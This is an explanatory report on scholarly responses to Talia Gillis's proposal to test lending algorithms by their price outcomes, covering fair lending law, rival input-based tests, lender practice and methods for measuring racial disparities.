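# Reception and criticism of Talia Gillis's outcome-based approach to algorithmic discrimination

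## What Gillis argued and how her test works

US lenders usually base a borrower's interest rate on their estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. Federal law forbids them to discriminate on race, sex, age and other protected traits when setting rates. Lenders long relied on a few facts about each borrower and often let a loan officer or broker decide the final terms. Many now use machine-learning algorithms, which search large sets of records for the combination of facts that best predicts default.

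Talia Gillis, who teaches law at Columbia, argued in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that fair lending law is poorly suited to policing pricing algorithms because it focuses on the inputs to a pricing decision. She proposed that regulators examine the resulting prices instead. Under her outcome-based test, a regulator applies a lender's pricing rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers and compares the prices across groups. Other scholars dispute her case against restricting inputs, the measurements and baseline the test needs, and the test's fit with discrimination law.

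### Discrimination in lending law

The main laws against lending discrimination are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers home loans and other housing transactions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all credit. Both prohibit discrimination based on race, religion and sex. The housing statute also covers disability and familial status, while the credit statute also covers age, marital status and income from public assistance.

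Lawyers sort claims under these statutes into two doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. People often call it intentional discrimination, but it does not require hostility. Gillis thinks it probably covers a lender who uses race only because race helps to predict default. Disparate impact covers a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification.

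Courts first developed the procedure for disparate impact cases in employment law, beginning with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The employer in that case required a high school diploma and an aptitude test. The plaintiff must first show a disparity and identify the policy that caused it. The burden then shifts to the defendant, who must give a business justification for the policy. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory way to reach the same goal.

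Gillis stresses that this procedure quickly turns from outcomes to inputs. A plaintiff begins with a gap in prices but must immediately identify the policy behind it, and the rest of the case is about that policy and the reasons for it. In a group of mortgage cases from around 2008, Black and Hispanic borrowers had paid more than the lenders' base rates could explain. Nobody could reconstruct each broker's reasoning, so the plaintiffs challenged the lenders' practice of giving brokers discretion over the final terms.

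Gillis addressed her proposal to regulators and named the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as one that could adopt it, but the law has changed since she wrote. In 2015 the Supreme Court had confirmed that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It had not done so for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, where the doctrine rested on lower courts and the CFPB. The CFPB has now withdrawn its support. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in force since July 21, 2026 removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the credit statute. Two nonprofit groups sued over the change in October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to rescind its own disparate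 impact regulations. Rescinding them would leave the courts to decide when such claims succeed, as Lehman explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026).

### Two ways for an input to be biased

Much of Gillis's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of biased input. One kind, which she calls "biased world" inputs, measures a fact correctly, but the fact reflects earlier unfairness. If employers underpay women, women's incomes really are lower, and a lender who uses income to set loan prices carries the employers' discrimination into the credit market. Her other examples include debts that minority borrowers took on from high-interest lenders who had targeted them.

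The second kind, "biased measurement," comes from how the characteristic is defined or estimated. For example, credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so ten years of on-time rent payments don't improve a tenant's score. Similarly, a lender that cares about ability but can't observe it may use education as a proxy. If minority applicants are less likely to have gone to college than other applicants of the same ability, the proxy understates their ability.

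Gillis doubts that a legal rule based on this distinction could work. Such a rule would excuse lenders for the state of the world and hold them responsible for their measurements. But income may suffer from both problems at once, and data can show that an input is correlated with race without showing why.

The distinction explains why she refuses to predict whether algorithms will help or harm minority borrowers. An algorithm that draws on more data will probably pick up more traces of past disadvantage, and it can adjust prices to smaller differences between people. But it may also find better measurements. A lender that adds rent payments to credit scores could narrow a gap that the scores alone had produced. In her view, one can find out which effect is larger only by experiment.

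### The simulated lender

Gillis illustrates her argument with a hypothetical lender. She used a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston dataset of mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The dataset records whether a lender approved each application but not whether the borrower repaid, so she simulated the defaults. She fitted a model of which applications lenders had denied and scaled the denial rates to match published default statistics.

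Her lender used a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The lender trained it on more than 40 variables for each of 2,000 borrowers, then used it to predict default for another 2,000. Although Gillis left race out of the inputs, the predictions still differed by race, with a larger share of white applicants at the low-risk end.

She also compared the forest with a linear regression that used only four variables: housing costs relative to income, total debt payments relative to income, loan length, and whether the rate was fixed. The forest spread borrowers over a wider range of predicted risk. A wider spread can mean wider gaps between groups, but this comparison did not measure those gaps. It also changed both the number of inputs and the method.

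Because the defaults are simulated, the exercise can show that an algorithm is capable of behaving in a certain way, but not how often real lenders' algorithms do so. A "default" in this dataset is essentially a rescaled version of a loan officer's judgment, and Gillis warns readers not to treat the figures as real-world observations.

### Three input restrictions and her case against them

An input restriction is a rule that limits which facts about a borrower an algorithm may use. Gillis considers three.

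The simplest approach excludes protected traits from the data. Goldman Sachs relied on this idea in 2019, after a man complained that his Apple Card credit line was twenty times his wife's. The bank answered that its algorithms did not have the customer's gender. Gillis replies that other facts about a person can reveal the trait. Suppose a lender removes age from its data but predicts default from Amazon purchases. If age is closely related to default, the algorithm will tend to infer age from what people buy. Gillis tested this on the Boston data by removing age and using the remaining variables to predict whether each applicant was above or below the area's median age. The predictions were highly accurate. This result does not depend on the simulated defaults in the way the pricing exercise does, because applicants' ages are in the original records.

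In an earlier paper, *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) ran a related simulation. They priced loans for the same kind of borrowers with race as an input, then without it, and then without either race or the ten variables most correlated with it. Dropping race hardly changed the differences in predicted risk among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Dropping the ten other variables as well narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them. The first result is weaker than it looks because Gillis and Spiess had built their model so that race had no effect on default beyond the borrower's other characteristics, and an algorithm with access to those characteristics had little use for race. The third run is more informative because it removed variables that could matter.

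They also argued, from reasoning about credit scores rather than a simulated result, that excluding race can widen price gaps. If a credit bureau lowers scores for loans from finance companies, and minority borrowers use such companies more often, a minority borrower with a score of 660 might be as safe as a white borrower with 700. Each might have a 5 percent chance of default, while a white borrower with 660 has an 8 percent chance. A race-aware model, one that receives race as an input or whose designers take race into account, can learn a different relationship between score and risk for each group. A model without race has to give everyone at 660 the same prediction. If nine in ten of those borrowers are white, that prediction is 7.7 percent, and the minority borrower is charged for that risk rather than the actual 5 percent.

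The numbers are only an illustration, and the effect depends on which way the measurement errs. If the score had made minority borrowers look less risky than they were, adding race would have raised their prices. Gillis returned to the point in *The Input Fallacy* with a simulated example in which a race-aware model reduced disparities. However, a lender's use of such a model would be disparate treatment as the term is usually understood.

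A second restriction extends the ban to proxies, meaning permitted inputs, or combinations of inputs, that stand in for a protected trait. In 2019, HUD proposed letting lenders defend an algorithm by showing that it did not materially rely on close proxies, but it dropped the sections on algorithms from its final rule the next year. Gillis objects that there is no agreed definition of a proxy, and that people cannot spot proxies that arise from interactions among many variables. In her data, ordinary loan variables predicted race better than zip codes, the textbook proxy, so banning only zip codes would have removed the weaker predictor.

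The third restriction allows only inputs that a regulator has approved in advance. This gives the regulator more control, but the approved inputs would probably be the traditional ones, which can also act as proxies. Gillis also expects predictions to become much less accurate, and she worries most about people without conventional credit histories. CFPB figures for 2010 show that about 11 percent of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3 percent had one too limited or too old to score. Black and Latino consumers were more likely than white consumers to have no record. Allowing only traditional inputs would continue to exclude these people, even where rent or utility payments could show that they were likely to repay.

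Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief, common to all three approaches, that inspecting an algorithm's inputs can show whether it discriminates. Under traditional law, courts look for causes, such as whether race caused a decision or a policy caused a disparity. Machine learning instead relies on correlations that predict well, and many different sets of them often predict equally well. Gillis and Spiess showed this by drawing ten samples from one population and fitting a lasso regression, which selects the variables it uses, to each. The selected variables varied widely between samples, but when they plotted the predictions from the first three samples by racial group, the distributions looked much alike. A court that asked which variable caused the disparity might therefore get a different answer for each sample, even though the prices were practically the same.

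### The test

The alternative begins with the lender fixing its pricing rule. An algorithm makes this possible because, once finished, it can return a price for any hypothetical borrower before the lender has made any loans. A broker's prices are known only after the broker has charged them.

Next the regulator applies the rule to a dataset of hypothetical borrowers. Gillis and Spiess had earlier proposed a similar "discrimination stress test," which they compared to the stress tests in which banks report how they would fare in an imaginary recession set by the Federal Reserve. The regulator's dataset contains race and other protected traits, so the lender need not have collected them. This is useful for non-mortgage loans, where lenders have no duty to record race equivalent to the one mortgage lenders have. Gillis and Spiess advised regulators to use the same borrowers for every lender,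 so that differences in the results come from the pricing rules. They also wanted regulators to keep the exact dataset secret, in case lenders tuned their rules to it.

The choice of borrowers can change the test's result. Gillis and Spiess applied the same rule to two parts of the Boston area and found that predicted risk differed markedly by race in Suffolk County, which is more urban, but much less in the more rural areas. They concluded that a regulator should choose the population to suit its purpose. For example, a regulator concerned with a lender's effect on the places it serves might use borrowers from those places instead of a national sample.

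Finally, the regulator judges the disparities. Gillis compares her method to the first step of a disparate impact case and proposes two questions that the regulator can use it to answer.

One question in Gillis's test is whether the pricing rule charges similarly situated borrowers the same. To ask it, the regulator needs a "similarly situated set", which contains the characteristics it accepts as legitimate reasons for charging two borrowers different prices. Let *x* be everything the rule takes into account about a borrower, *f(x)* the price, and *s* the borrower's characteristics in the similarly situated set. Equal treatment means that among borrowers with the same *s*, the prices *f(x)* have the same distribution in every group, within some tolerance.

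Gillis and Spiess give income, credit score and job tenure as a possible set. Under that set, Hispanic and white borrowers could still pay different prices on average, so long as the differences reflected those three factors. Each addition to the set makes a finding of disparity less likely, and if the regulator included everything that predicts default, the algorithm would pass by definition. Gillis and Spiess therefore treat the contents of the set as a moral and political choice for lawmakers and regulators rather than a statistical question. They also distinguish the set from a restriction on inputs, since a lender may use facts outside it and still pass if those facts do not correlate with race or their effect stays within the tolerance.

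The other question is whether the rule widens or narrows disparities relative to a baseline pricing method. Gillis suggests the lender's non-algorithmic method as one possible baseline. She cites a CFPB report on one algorithmic lender whose model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest costs 16 percent lower on approved loans. Those figures describe applicants as a whole, so to answer her question a regulator would have to break such results down by group under both methods.

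The two questions can have different answers. An algorithm might charge Black borrowers more than similarly situated white borrowers, and so fail the first test, but still produce a smaller gap than the brokers it replaced. Gillis deliberately sets no exact threshold for discrimination because, she argues, the criteria are still in dispute. Gillis and Spiess likewise left the regulator to decide how much disparity to tolerate. They considered the best-known numerical standard in the field, the "four-fifths rule" of employment law, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect when it falls below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. They set it aside as a poor fit for credit pricing, which has no single cutoff that people pass or fail.

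## Is restricting inputs really a mistake?

Before Gillis, the legal scholar Anupam Chander had suggested judging algorithms by their results. Gillis cites his *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017), a review of a book by the law professor Frank Pasquale. Pasquale warned that companies were making more and more decisions with secret algorithms, and his main remedy was transparency. Chander doubted that reading the code would reveal much, because programmers seldom write discrimination into it. They would have to spell out the prejudice step by step and get it past colleagues who review the code. He worried more about the data. For example, a college might use an algorithm to pick the applicants who will do best in the job market. If employers favor white graduates, the algorithm may come to prefer applicants from mostly white zip codes and high schools, even though its code looks neutral.

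Chander therefore wanted outsiders to examine an algorithm's inputs and outputs. His key question was whether Black people or women get worse results than others with the same relevant characteristics, which is close to what Gillis later asked about similarly situated borrowers. But Gillis offers regulators only a way to measure disparities, while Chander calls for "algorithmic affirmative action," his phrase for any active effort to correct unequal opportunity, including designing algorithms with race and sex in mind.

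Chander is also more open to input restrictions. His examples of affirmative action include a company that left applicants' home neighborhoods out of its hiring algorithm and Uber, which hid a passenger's photo and destination until the driver had accepted the trip. Withholding information may work well with a driver, who has little other information to use. But Gillis's objection applies to the hiring algorithm, since the remaining variables may reveal much of what the company left out.

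### What the two sides agree on

Scholars widely accept part of Gillis's case, that blinding a model to race or sex will not prevent biased results. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, reports that researchers agree on this even though they disagree about how to define fairness. She also doesn't think removing proxies is a simple fix, because race affects so much of American life that a model without everything correlated with race might be useless. Discarding data on race also makes bias harder to detect.

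Kim also says that blinding can make bias worse, citing Gillis and Spiess in a footnote. She summarizes them as finding that excluding traits such as race from mortgage data increased pricing gaps, which overstates their result. Dropping race hardly changed the gaps in their mortgage simulation, and the widening came from a hypothetical example about credit scores. The footnote does not endorse the outcome-based test, and Kim's own argument is about which race-aware models are legal.

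Scholars generally agree that blinding is not enough, but they disagree about whether regulators should stop policing inputs. The main rival to Gillis's proposal comes from scholars who agree that blinding falls short and want regulators to police inputs more carefully.

### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, who are law and finance professors at Berkeley, agree with Gillis and Spiess that an algorithm can penalize minority borrowers without using race. Their working paper, *Algorithmic Accountability*, proposes a statistical test for each input, called the input accountability test, which takes its logic from employment law.

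In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), women challenged Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The prison system said guards had to be strong, and it used applicants' size instead of measuring their strength. The Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but rejected the size rule, because the state had not shown how height and weight related to the amount of strength the job needed. Bartlett and colleagues draw two conditions from the case. The quality an employer is looking for, which they call the target, must be legitimate, and the facts used to estimate it must not systematically penalize members of a protected group who have that quality.

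To check the second condition for height, a statistician needs data on people whose strength is known, such as current guards. The statistician first splits each person's height into the part that strength predicts and a remainder:

*height* = *a* × *strength* + *remainder*

Then the statistician checks whether the remainder still differs by sex:

*remainder* = *b₀* + *b₁* × *female*

If *b₁* is not zero, height fails and the employer must stop using it. Suppose a man and a woman are equally strong but he is taller. The first equation predicts the same height for both, so her remainder is smaller than his. If that pattern holds across the guards, a minimum height will turn away women who are strong enough for the job.

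An input can pass Bartlett and colleagues' test and still produce unequal results. If fewer women than men have the strength a job requires, an employer that measures strength perfectly will still reject more women. They would accept that. They would also let a lender charge one group more on average if its members were less creditworthy, even where past discrimination had made them so. They would address that inequality separately, through subsidized loans and similar programs. Their approach depends on distinguishing biased measurement from a biased world, and Gillis doubts that the law can do that.

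Which inputs a lender may use depends largely on what they are allowed to predict. Bartlett and colleagues read the courts as accepting only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal lending outcomes. On this reading, a lender could not defend an input by showing that it identifies people who rarely compare loan offers, even if charging those people more is profitable. In other research, they found that minority borrowers paid online lenders more at the same level of credit risk, which is consistent with lenders charging more to people who rarely compare offers.

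A poor measure of the target can undermine the exercise. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a health insurer's algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how sick the patient was. Black patients had incurred lower costs for the same illnesses, so they received worse care. Lenders face a similar problem because they never observe creditworthiness, only whether a borrower defaulted, which also depends on luck.

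The group tried the test on about 300,000 consumer loans from a lender in Eastern Europe and presented the results in slides titled *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020). They treated some variables, including income, credit scores and past delinquencies, as fundamentals of creditworthiness, then tested 37 others, on matters such as occupation, housing and family life, for bias against women. Because even trivial differences are statistically significant in a sample that large, they compared a randomly chosen woman with a randomly chosen man and ignored an input if the chance of one ranking above the other was within a percentage point of 50%.

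Three of the 37 inputs failed, including whether the borrower had a non-civil marriage. People in such marriages defaulted less, so the model rated them more favorably, but women were less likely to be in one than men with the same fundamentals.

Removing the three failed inputs reduced accuracy only slightly. Bartlett and colleagues measured accuracy on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model using only the fundamentals scored 0.7217, and the full model scored 0.7434. Without the three inputs, the model scored 0.7409, so it kept almost nine-tenths of the improvement from the extra variables.

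### Their objections to judging outcomes

Bartlett and colleagues aim their criticism of outcome-based rules at Gillis and Spiess's earlier paper, not at *The Input Fallacy*. They mainly object that a fair outcome can be defined in many ways and an algorithm often cannot satisfy every definition. They describe a tool that the criminologist Richard Berk and his team built to predict whether defendants awaiting trial would commit violent crimes if released. The team adjusted the tool so that released defendants had the same re-arrest rate in each racial group. Because minority defendants had a higher re-arrest rate overall, equalizing the rates among those released required detaining more minority defendants who would not have been re-arrested and releasing more non-minority defendants who would have been.

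They also worry that adjusting outcomes can hide the cause of a disparity. If police prejudice raises the re-arrest rate of minority defendants, a tool that equalizes release rates might conceal that prejudice. And they think such adjustments are probably illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores.

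The Berk example and *Ricci* both concern changing outcomes, whereas Gillis proposes measuring them, which a regulator can do without changing anyone's price. But her method mostly postpones the problems they raise, because a lender that fails her test will have to change something, and then it faces the same choice between definitions and perhaps the same legal risk. Bartlett and colleagues also ask how much disparity an outcome rule should permit. Gillis and Spiess had left that to the regulator, so the criticism is fair, although an input test needs a tolerance too. The one-percentage-point margin in the Eastern European trial was a similar choice.

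Gillis and Spiess argue against regulating inputs partly because the variables a model selects can change from one sample to the next. Bartlett and colleagues have a good answer: a lender eventually has to settle on one model, and a regulator can then examine the variables in it. The instability makes it risky to say that a variable causes default, but regulators can still check whether the variable disadvantages women who would repay.

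Like Gillis, Bartlett and colleagues read existing law as focused on inputs, but they want to keep it that way. Kim and Eisler (2026), writing about disparate impact in general, argue instead that the doctrine developed to police opaque decisions through their outcomes, and they call the human mind the original black box. They add that an algorithm is a single process, which a plaintiff can identify as the practice that caused the harm. On that view, a plaintiff might be able to challenge the whole algorithm without singling out an input.

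### How far Gillis's reply goes

Gillis does not run the input accountability test in *The Input Fallacy*, but she predicts that even the ordinary inputs to credit pricing would probably fail it. If they did, lenders might have to stop tailoring prices to individual borrowers.

Her prediction is convincing for the stricter of the two versions she distinguishes, in which a lender must check every input, including income, against default itself. Whether people defaulted explains little of the variation in their incomes, because plenty of rich and poor borrowers repay. If white borrowers who repaid still have higher incomes on average than Black borrowers who repaid, the part of income that default doesn't explain will be correlated with race, and income will fail the check. The same goes for most of the facts lenders use.

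The Eastern European trial used the milder version, in which the lender may use the fundamentals and has to test only the other inputs. Gillis's prediction looks too pessimistic for this version, since 34 of 37 inputs passed and lenders could still have priced loans individually. In her own simulation, limiting the algorithm to a few traditional inputs made it less accurate, but that restriction was much stricter than the trial's. The trial also isn't a close match for American lending, because it tested for bias by sex. Many more inputs might fail a test for race in the United States, where race is closely tied to wealth and to where people live.

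The milder version also requires someone to decide what counts as a fundamental, and Gillis's stronger objection is to that step. Bartlett and colleagues would start from an economic model in which the money available to repay a loan depends on things like income, wealth and existing debt. Gillis answers that nobody knows the true model. For example, research on very small loans in developing countries suggests that people may be more likely to repay when their neighbors can see whether they do, because they care about their reputations. If the model omits a cause of repayment that is more common among minority borrowers, a regulator could exclude the input that captures it and make those borrowers' predicted risk less accurate. Lenders also rarely observe wealth directly, so they infer it from other facts. The category of fundamentals can become loose, as in the slides, where it includes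 whether borrowers own a car and how old the car is.

Neither version deals fully with combinations of inputs. Two variables might each pass alone but reveal a borrower's sex when an algorithm combines them. Bartlett and colleagues list such interactions among the difficulties in applying their test, and the slides leave them for later work. These interactions are the best reason to check prices as well as inputs, but a weaker reason to stop checking inputs, since a regulator could find and remove a variable like non-civil marriage before the lender charged anyone.

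### What lenders actually do

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Fair Lending Model* that lenders already do some input restriction and some outcome testing. They interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. The study describes practice and was not designed to test Gillis's argument. They recruited participants partly through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common each practice is across the industry.

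Participants described reviewing a model's inputs to prevent disparate treatment. Reviewers look for protected traits and obvious proxies, ask whether each variable is intuitively connected to creditworthiness, and may calculate how closely it correlates with a protected trait. A regulator said many institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear link to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and lenders may not use red ones. These reviews combine all three input restrictions that Gillis criticizes.

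Gillis would expect reviewers to miss some strong proxies, because she concludes that ordinary loan variables predicted race better than zip codes did in her data. But on the same accuracy scale as above, she reports 0.86 for zip code areas and 0.79 for the loan variables, which would make zip codes the better predictor. Her description of the graph agrees with her conclusion, so she may have swapped the two numbers.

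For models with the most legal risk, such as those that set prices, lenders also look at outcomes by group. Most of the participants said that if they find a disparity they consider too large, their main response is to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and check the results. Black and colleagues call this "drop-one" analysis. It combines the two approaches, because the lender changes the inputs but uses the outcomes to decide which change to keep.

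Gillis's argument suggests that drop-one analysis will often achieve little, because a model retrained without one variable can recover much of the same information from the others. A few participants said some lenders go further, building thousands of candidate models with different designs and choosing the fairest of those that perform nearly as well as the best.

Many lenders also restrict what their own staff can see. Participants told Black and colleagues that a separate team usually tests for bias, and that the people who build the models have no access to data on race or sex. At some firms, the builders may not see the test results. One engineer said they "would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. Another firm gave its modelers a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could run it, for fear that they would use repeated runs to work out borrowers' demographics.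 Participants attributed these rules to fear of disparate treatment claims. The rules make it harder for builders to use outcome tests, because builders cannot see which design choices widen or narrow a gap.

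## Measuring groups and choosing a baseline

To compare prices by race, a regulator has to know each borrower's race. Mortgage lenders must record it under a 1989 amendment to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Other consumer lenders generally may not ask, so Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used estimates of race in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, their audit of about 80,000 personal loans from an online platform.

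Gillis's test avoids this problem only if the regulator can supply hypothetical borrowers from a dataset that records their race and every fact the pricing rule uses. The Boston data had about 40 variables, but online lenders' models often use thousands, according to Coots and colleagues, and many of those are proprietary. A regulator is unlikely to find a dataset that includes all of them along with race, so for most consumer loans it would probably have to use the lender's own applicants and estimate their race.

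### Estimating race

The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address. Census figures show how people with each surname divide among racial groups, and the method adjusts those shares for where the person lives:

*P(race | surname, neighborhood)* ∝ *P(race | surname)* × *P(neighborhood | race)*

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If one in 10,000 Black Americans lives in a particular neighborhood but only one in 40,000 white Americans does, the odds that a resident with that surname is Black are four to one, a probability of 80 percent.

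Errors in these estimates usually shrink the measured gap, because each estimated group contains some members of the other. Suppose Black borrowers pay 21 percent on average and white borrowers pay 19 percent. If a fifth of the borrowers labeled Black are white, and a twentieth of those labeled white are Black, the measured averages become 20.6 and 19.1 percent, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5.

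That calculation assumes the mistakes are unrelated to price, which may be wrong. The method is more likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white neighborhoods. If these borrowers are richer than other Black borrowers and pay less, the estimated gap could be too large. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that studies using estimated race usually err in the other direction and may greatly understate disparities. In their own data, about 15 percent of borrowers had names that gave no estimate. Their results were similar whether they used the probabilities as weights or assigned each person their most likely race. But both versions start from the same estimates, so they share any errors.

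Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, although governments and other institutions created racial categories and keep changing them. The paper predates Gillis's article and is not about lending. One of their examples is the dispute over an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The analysis used county records that listed "Hispanic" as a race, while the census treats it as an ethnicity. A journalist who worked on the analysis told them he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

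Hanna and colleagues still think auditors need to measure race to find out whom an algorithm harms. They reject a proposal to replace racial categories with ones that machine learning would infer from patterns of segregation. Their argument is a reason for anyone running a lending test to say exactly what the data record. The surname method estimates how people describe themselves on the census, but a broker who discriminates reacts to how a borrower looks or sounds.

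### Who is similarly situated?

Gillis treats the choice of characteristics for the similarly situated set as normative. A borrower's age, for example, may help to predict default, but the law generally forbids lenders to charge more because of it. She concedes that choosing the set resembles choosing approved inputs, but replies that lenders may also use facts outside it. A regulator would probably leave rent payments out of the set, yet a lender could use them if they improved its predictions without creating a large disparity. She also argues that a regulator can adjust an explicit set and see what changes, while a rule that allows whatever seems relevant to default hides the tradeoff between accuracy and other goals.

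This answer works for inputs that improve predictions without separating the groups. For other inputs, much of the difference disappears. If a variable outside the set predicts default and correlates with race, using it may cause the lender to fail the test, and the easiest remedy is to drop it. Rent is also a harder case than Gillis suggests. Suppose rent records show that minority borrowers with a given credit score are safer than white borrowers with the same score. The algorithm will charge the minority borrowers less, so similarly situated borrowers will pay different prices. The regulator would have to add rent to the set or decide that gaps in favor of minority borrowers don't count.

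Statisticians face a similar choice when they pick the control variables for a regression, and Gillis draws the comparison herself. A simple audit might fit this equation:

*price* = *a* + *b* × *minority* + *c* × *controls*

Here *b* is the price gap that remains after the controls. If the auditor leaves out debt, and minority borrowers have more of it, *b* will include the effect of debt and may suggest discrimination where there is none, which is called omitted-variable bias. Included-variable bias is the opposite mistake. Suppose a lender charges more to people who have borrowed from finance companies, although they are no riskier than other borrowers, and minority borrowers use those companies more often. An auditor who controls for finance-company loans will find no gap, because the control accounts for the overcharge. Coots and colleagues point out that if an auditor controls for everything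 a race-blind model uses, the regression will never show an effect of race.

On Gillis's normative reading, a regulator may deliberately omit a factor that explains price differences, having decided that it should not justify a higher price. The same omission would be a mistake for an economist trying to explain why prices differ. But Gillis admits that the set of controls could include characteristics that are themselves a source of disadvantage, such as credit scores, in which case her own test would have included-variable bias. She cites risk-adjusted regression, which controls for each borrower's estimated risk instead of a list of characteristics. The auditor then does not have to choose the list, but must accept risk as the only legitimate reason for a price difference.

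### Testing a formula that has no randomness

Auditors also want to know whether a gap could be due to chance in which borrowers they sampled. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the usual way of calculating this is invalid for algorithms. They don't cite Gillis, but one of the tests they examine addresses nearly the same question she raises about similarly situated borrowers.

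The standard formula for a regression's margin of error treats whatever the regression fails to explain as random noise. A pricing algorithm usually has no noise, because it gives the same borrower the same price every time. The regression leaves some of the price unexplained because the real pricing rule is more complicated than the auditor's equation, and the unexplained part may be larger in some neighborhoods than in others. The standard margin of error can therefore be too wide or too narrow. Huang and Hooker replace it with a "sandwich" estimator, which economists already use when errors vary in size.

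Huang and Hooker tried this on car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies across 923 zip codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Premiums averaged $482 in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, about 35 percent higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Insurance losses per vehicle were only about 12 percent higher. After controlling for losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, they found that each company charged $34 to $158 more a year in the minority zip codes.

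The corrected margins of error ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the standard ones, but all 34 companies failed under either method because the gaps were so large. The tolerance mattered more. Huang and Hooker required each company to show that its gap was within two limits, one on the ratio of prices and one on the difference in dollars. USAA Casualty charged about 10 percent more in minority zip codes, well within the ratio limit of 25 percent. It failed only because the difference was $35 and the dollar limit was $18.51. Gillis leaves the tolerance to regulators, whose choice would decide the result for a company like this one.

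The correction had a much larger effect on a second test, which checks whether an input acts as a proxy. The auditor estimates how strongly prices depend on local losses, then adds the minority label and estimates it again. If the effect of losses shrinks, losses had been acting as a proxy for race. The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same prices. Accounting for this dependence cut the margin of error by 92 percent on average. The number of companies with a statistically significant shift rose from none to all 34, and in 16 of them the shift also exceeded the 10 percent that Huang and Hooker had set as the minimum for concern.

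These results concern neighborhoods and a single type of driver, and the companies may have had better measures of risk than the public loss data. Estimating race would add a separate error that the sandwich method doesn't fix. The argument also applies only partly to Gillis's test, because a regulator needs a margin of error only if it treats the hypothetical borrowers as a sample of a larger population. If it cares only about a fixed set of borrowers, it can calculate every price and know the gap exactly.

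### Prices or repayment

Economists often test for discrimination by comparing how often borrowers from different groups repay their loans. The economist Gary Becker proposed this method, which is usually called the outcome test. This report calls it the repayment test to distinguish it from Gillis's test, which compares prices. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may have been approving only exceptionally safe Black applicants.

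Comparing repayment rates can mislead even when a lender holds everyone to one standard. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which a lender approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. Among approved borrowers, 71 percent repay in one group and 64 percent in the other, because the first group has more applicants far above the cutoff. Someone relying on the repayment test would wrongly conclude that the lender had been stricter with the first group. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality, because the averages include safe borrowers who were never near the margin between approval and rejection.

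Gaebler and Goel suggest also checking approval rates and inferring discrimination only if a group has both lower approval rates and higher repayment rates. In their example, the group that repays more often is also approved more often, so the combined test does not find discrimination. They prove that when the two signs agree, the conclusion is correct if a group's share of applicants steadily rises or falls as the chance of repayment increases. Data from an online lender roughly met this condition.

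Coots and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by comparing the lender's returns across groups. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, it should expect the same return from safe and risky borrowers alike. Higher returns from one group would suggest that the lender had overcharged that group. The researchers examined 79,251 three-year loans that the platform made in 2019 and calculated the annual return on each group's loans after defaults.

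| Group | Average interest rate | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers, but the lender earned less from them. By the profit standard, Black borrowers' loans were priced too low for their risk, and women's loans were priced too high. The range for white borrowers also covers Hispanic and Asian borrowers, whose returns were similar.

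To find the cause, Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the variables the platform used, since the platform would not share its risk scores. Without race or sex as inputs, the model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's real prices fit this explanation, because among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. The researchers also considered whether the lender had deliberately accepted lower returns from safer groups, but found that it had aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and men. A simulation using later applications suggested that differences in how people shop for loans did not explain the gap either.

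These findings complicate the case for race-aware models. In Gillis and Spiess's example, credit scores made minority borrowers look riskier than they were, so a model that included race would have lowered their prices. On this platform, the error was in the opposite direction. Coots and colleagues estimated that adding race and sex would raise Black borrowers' interest rates by 0.8 points, reduce their approval rate by about 3 points, and raise women's approval rate by 1.5 points.

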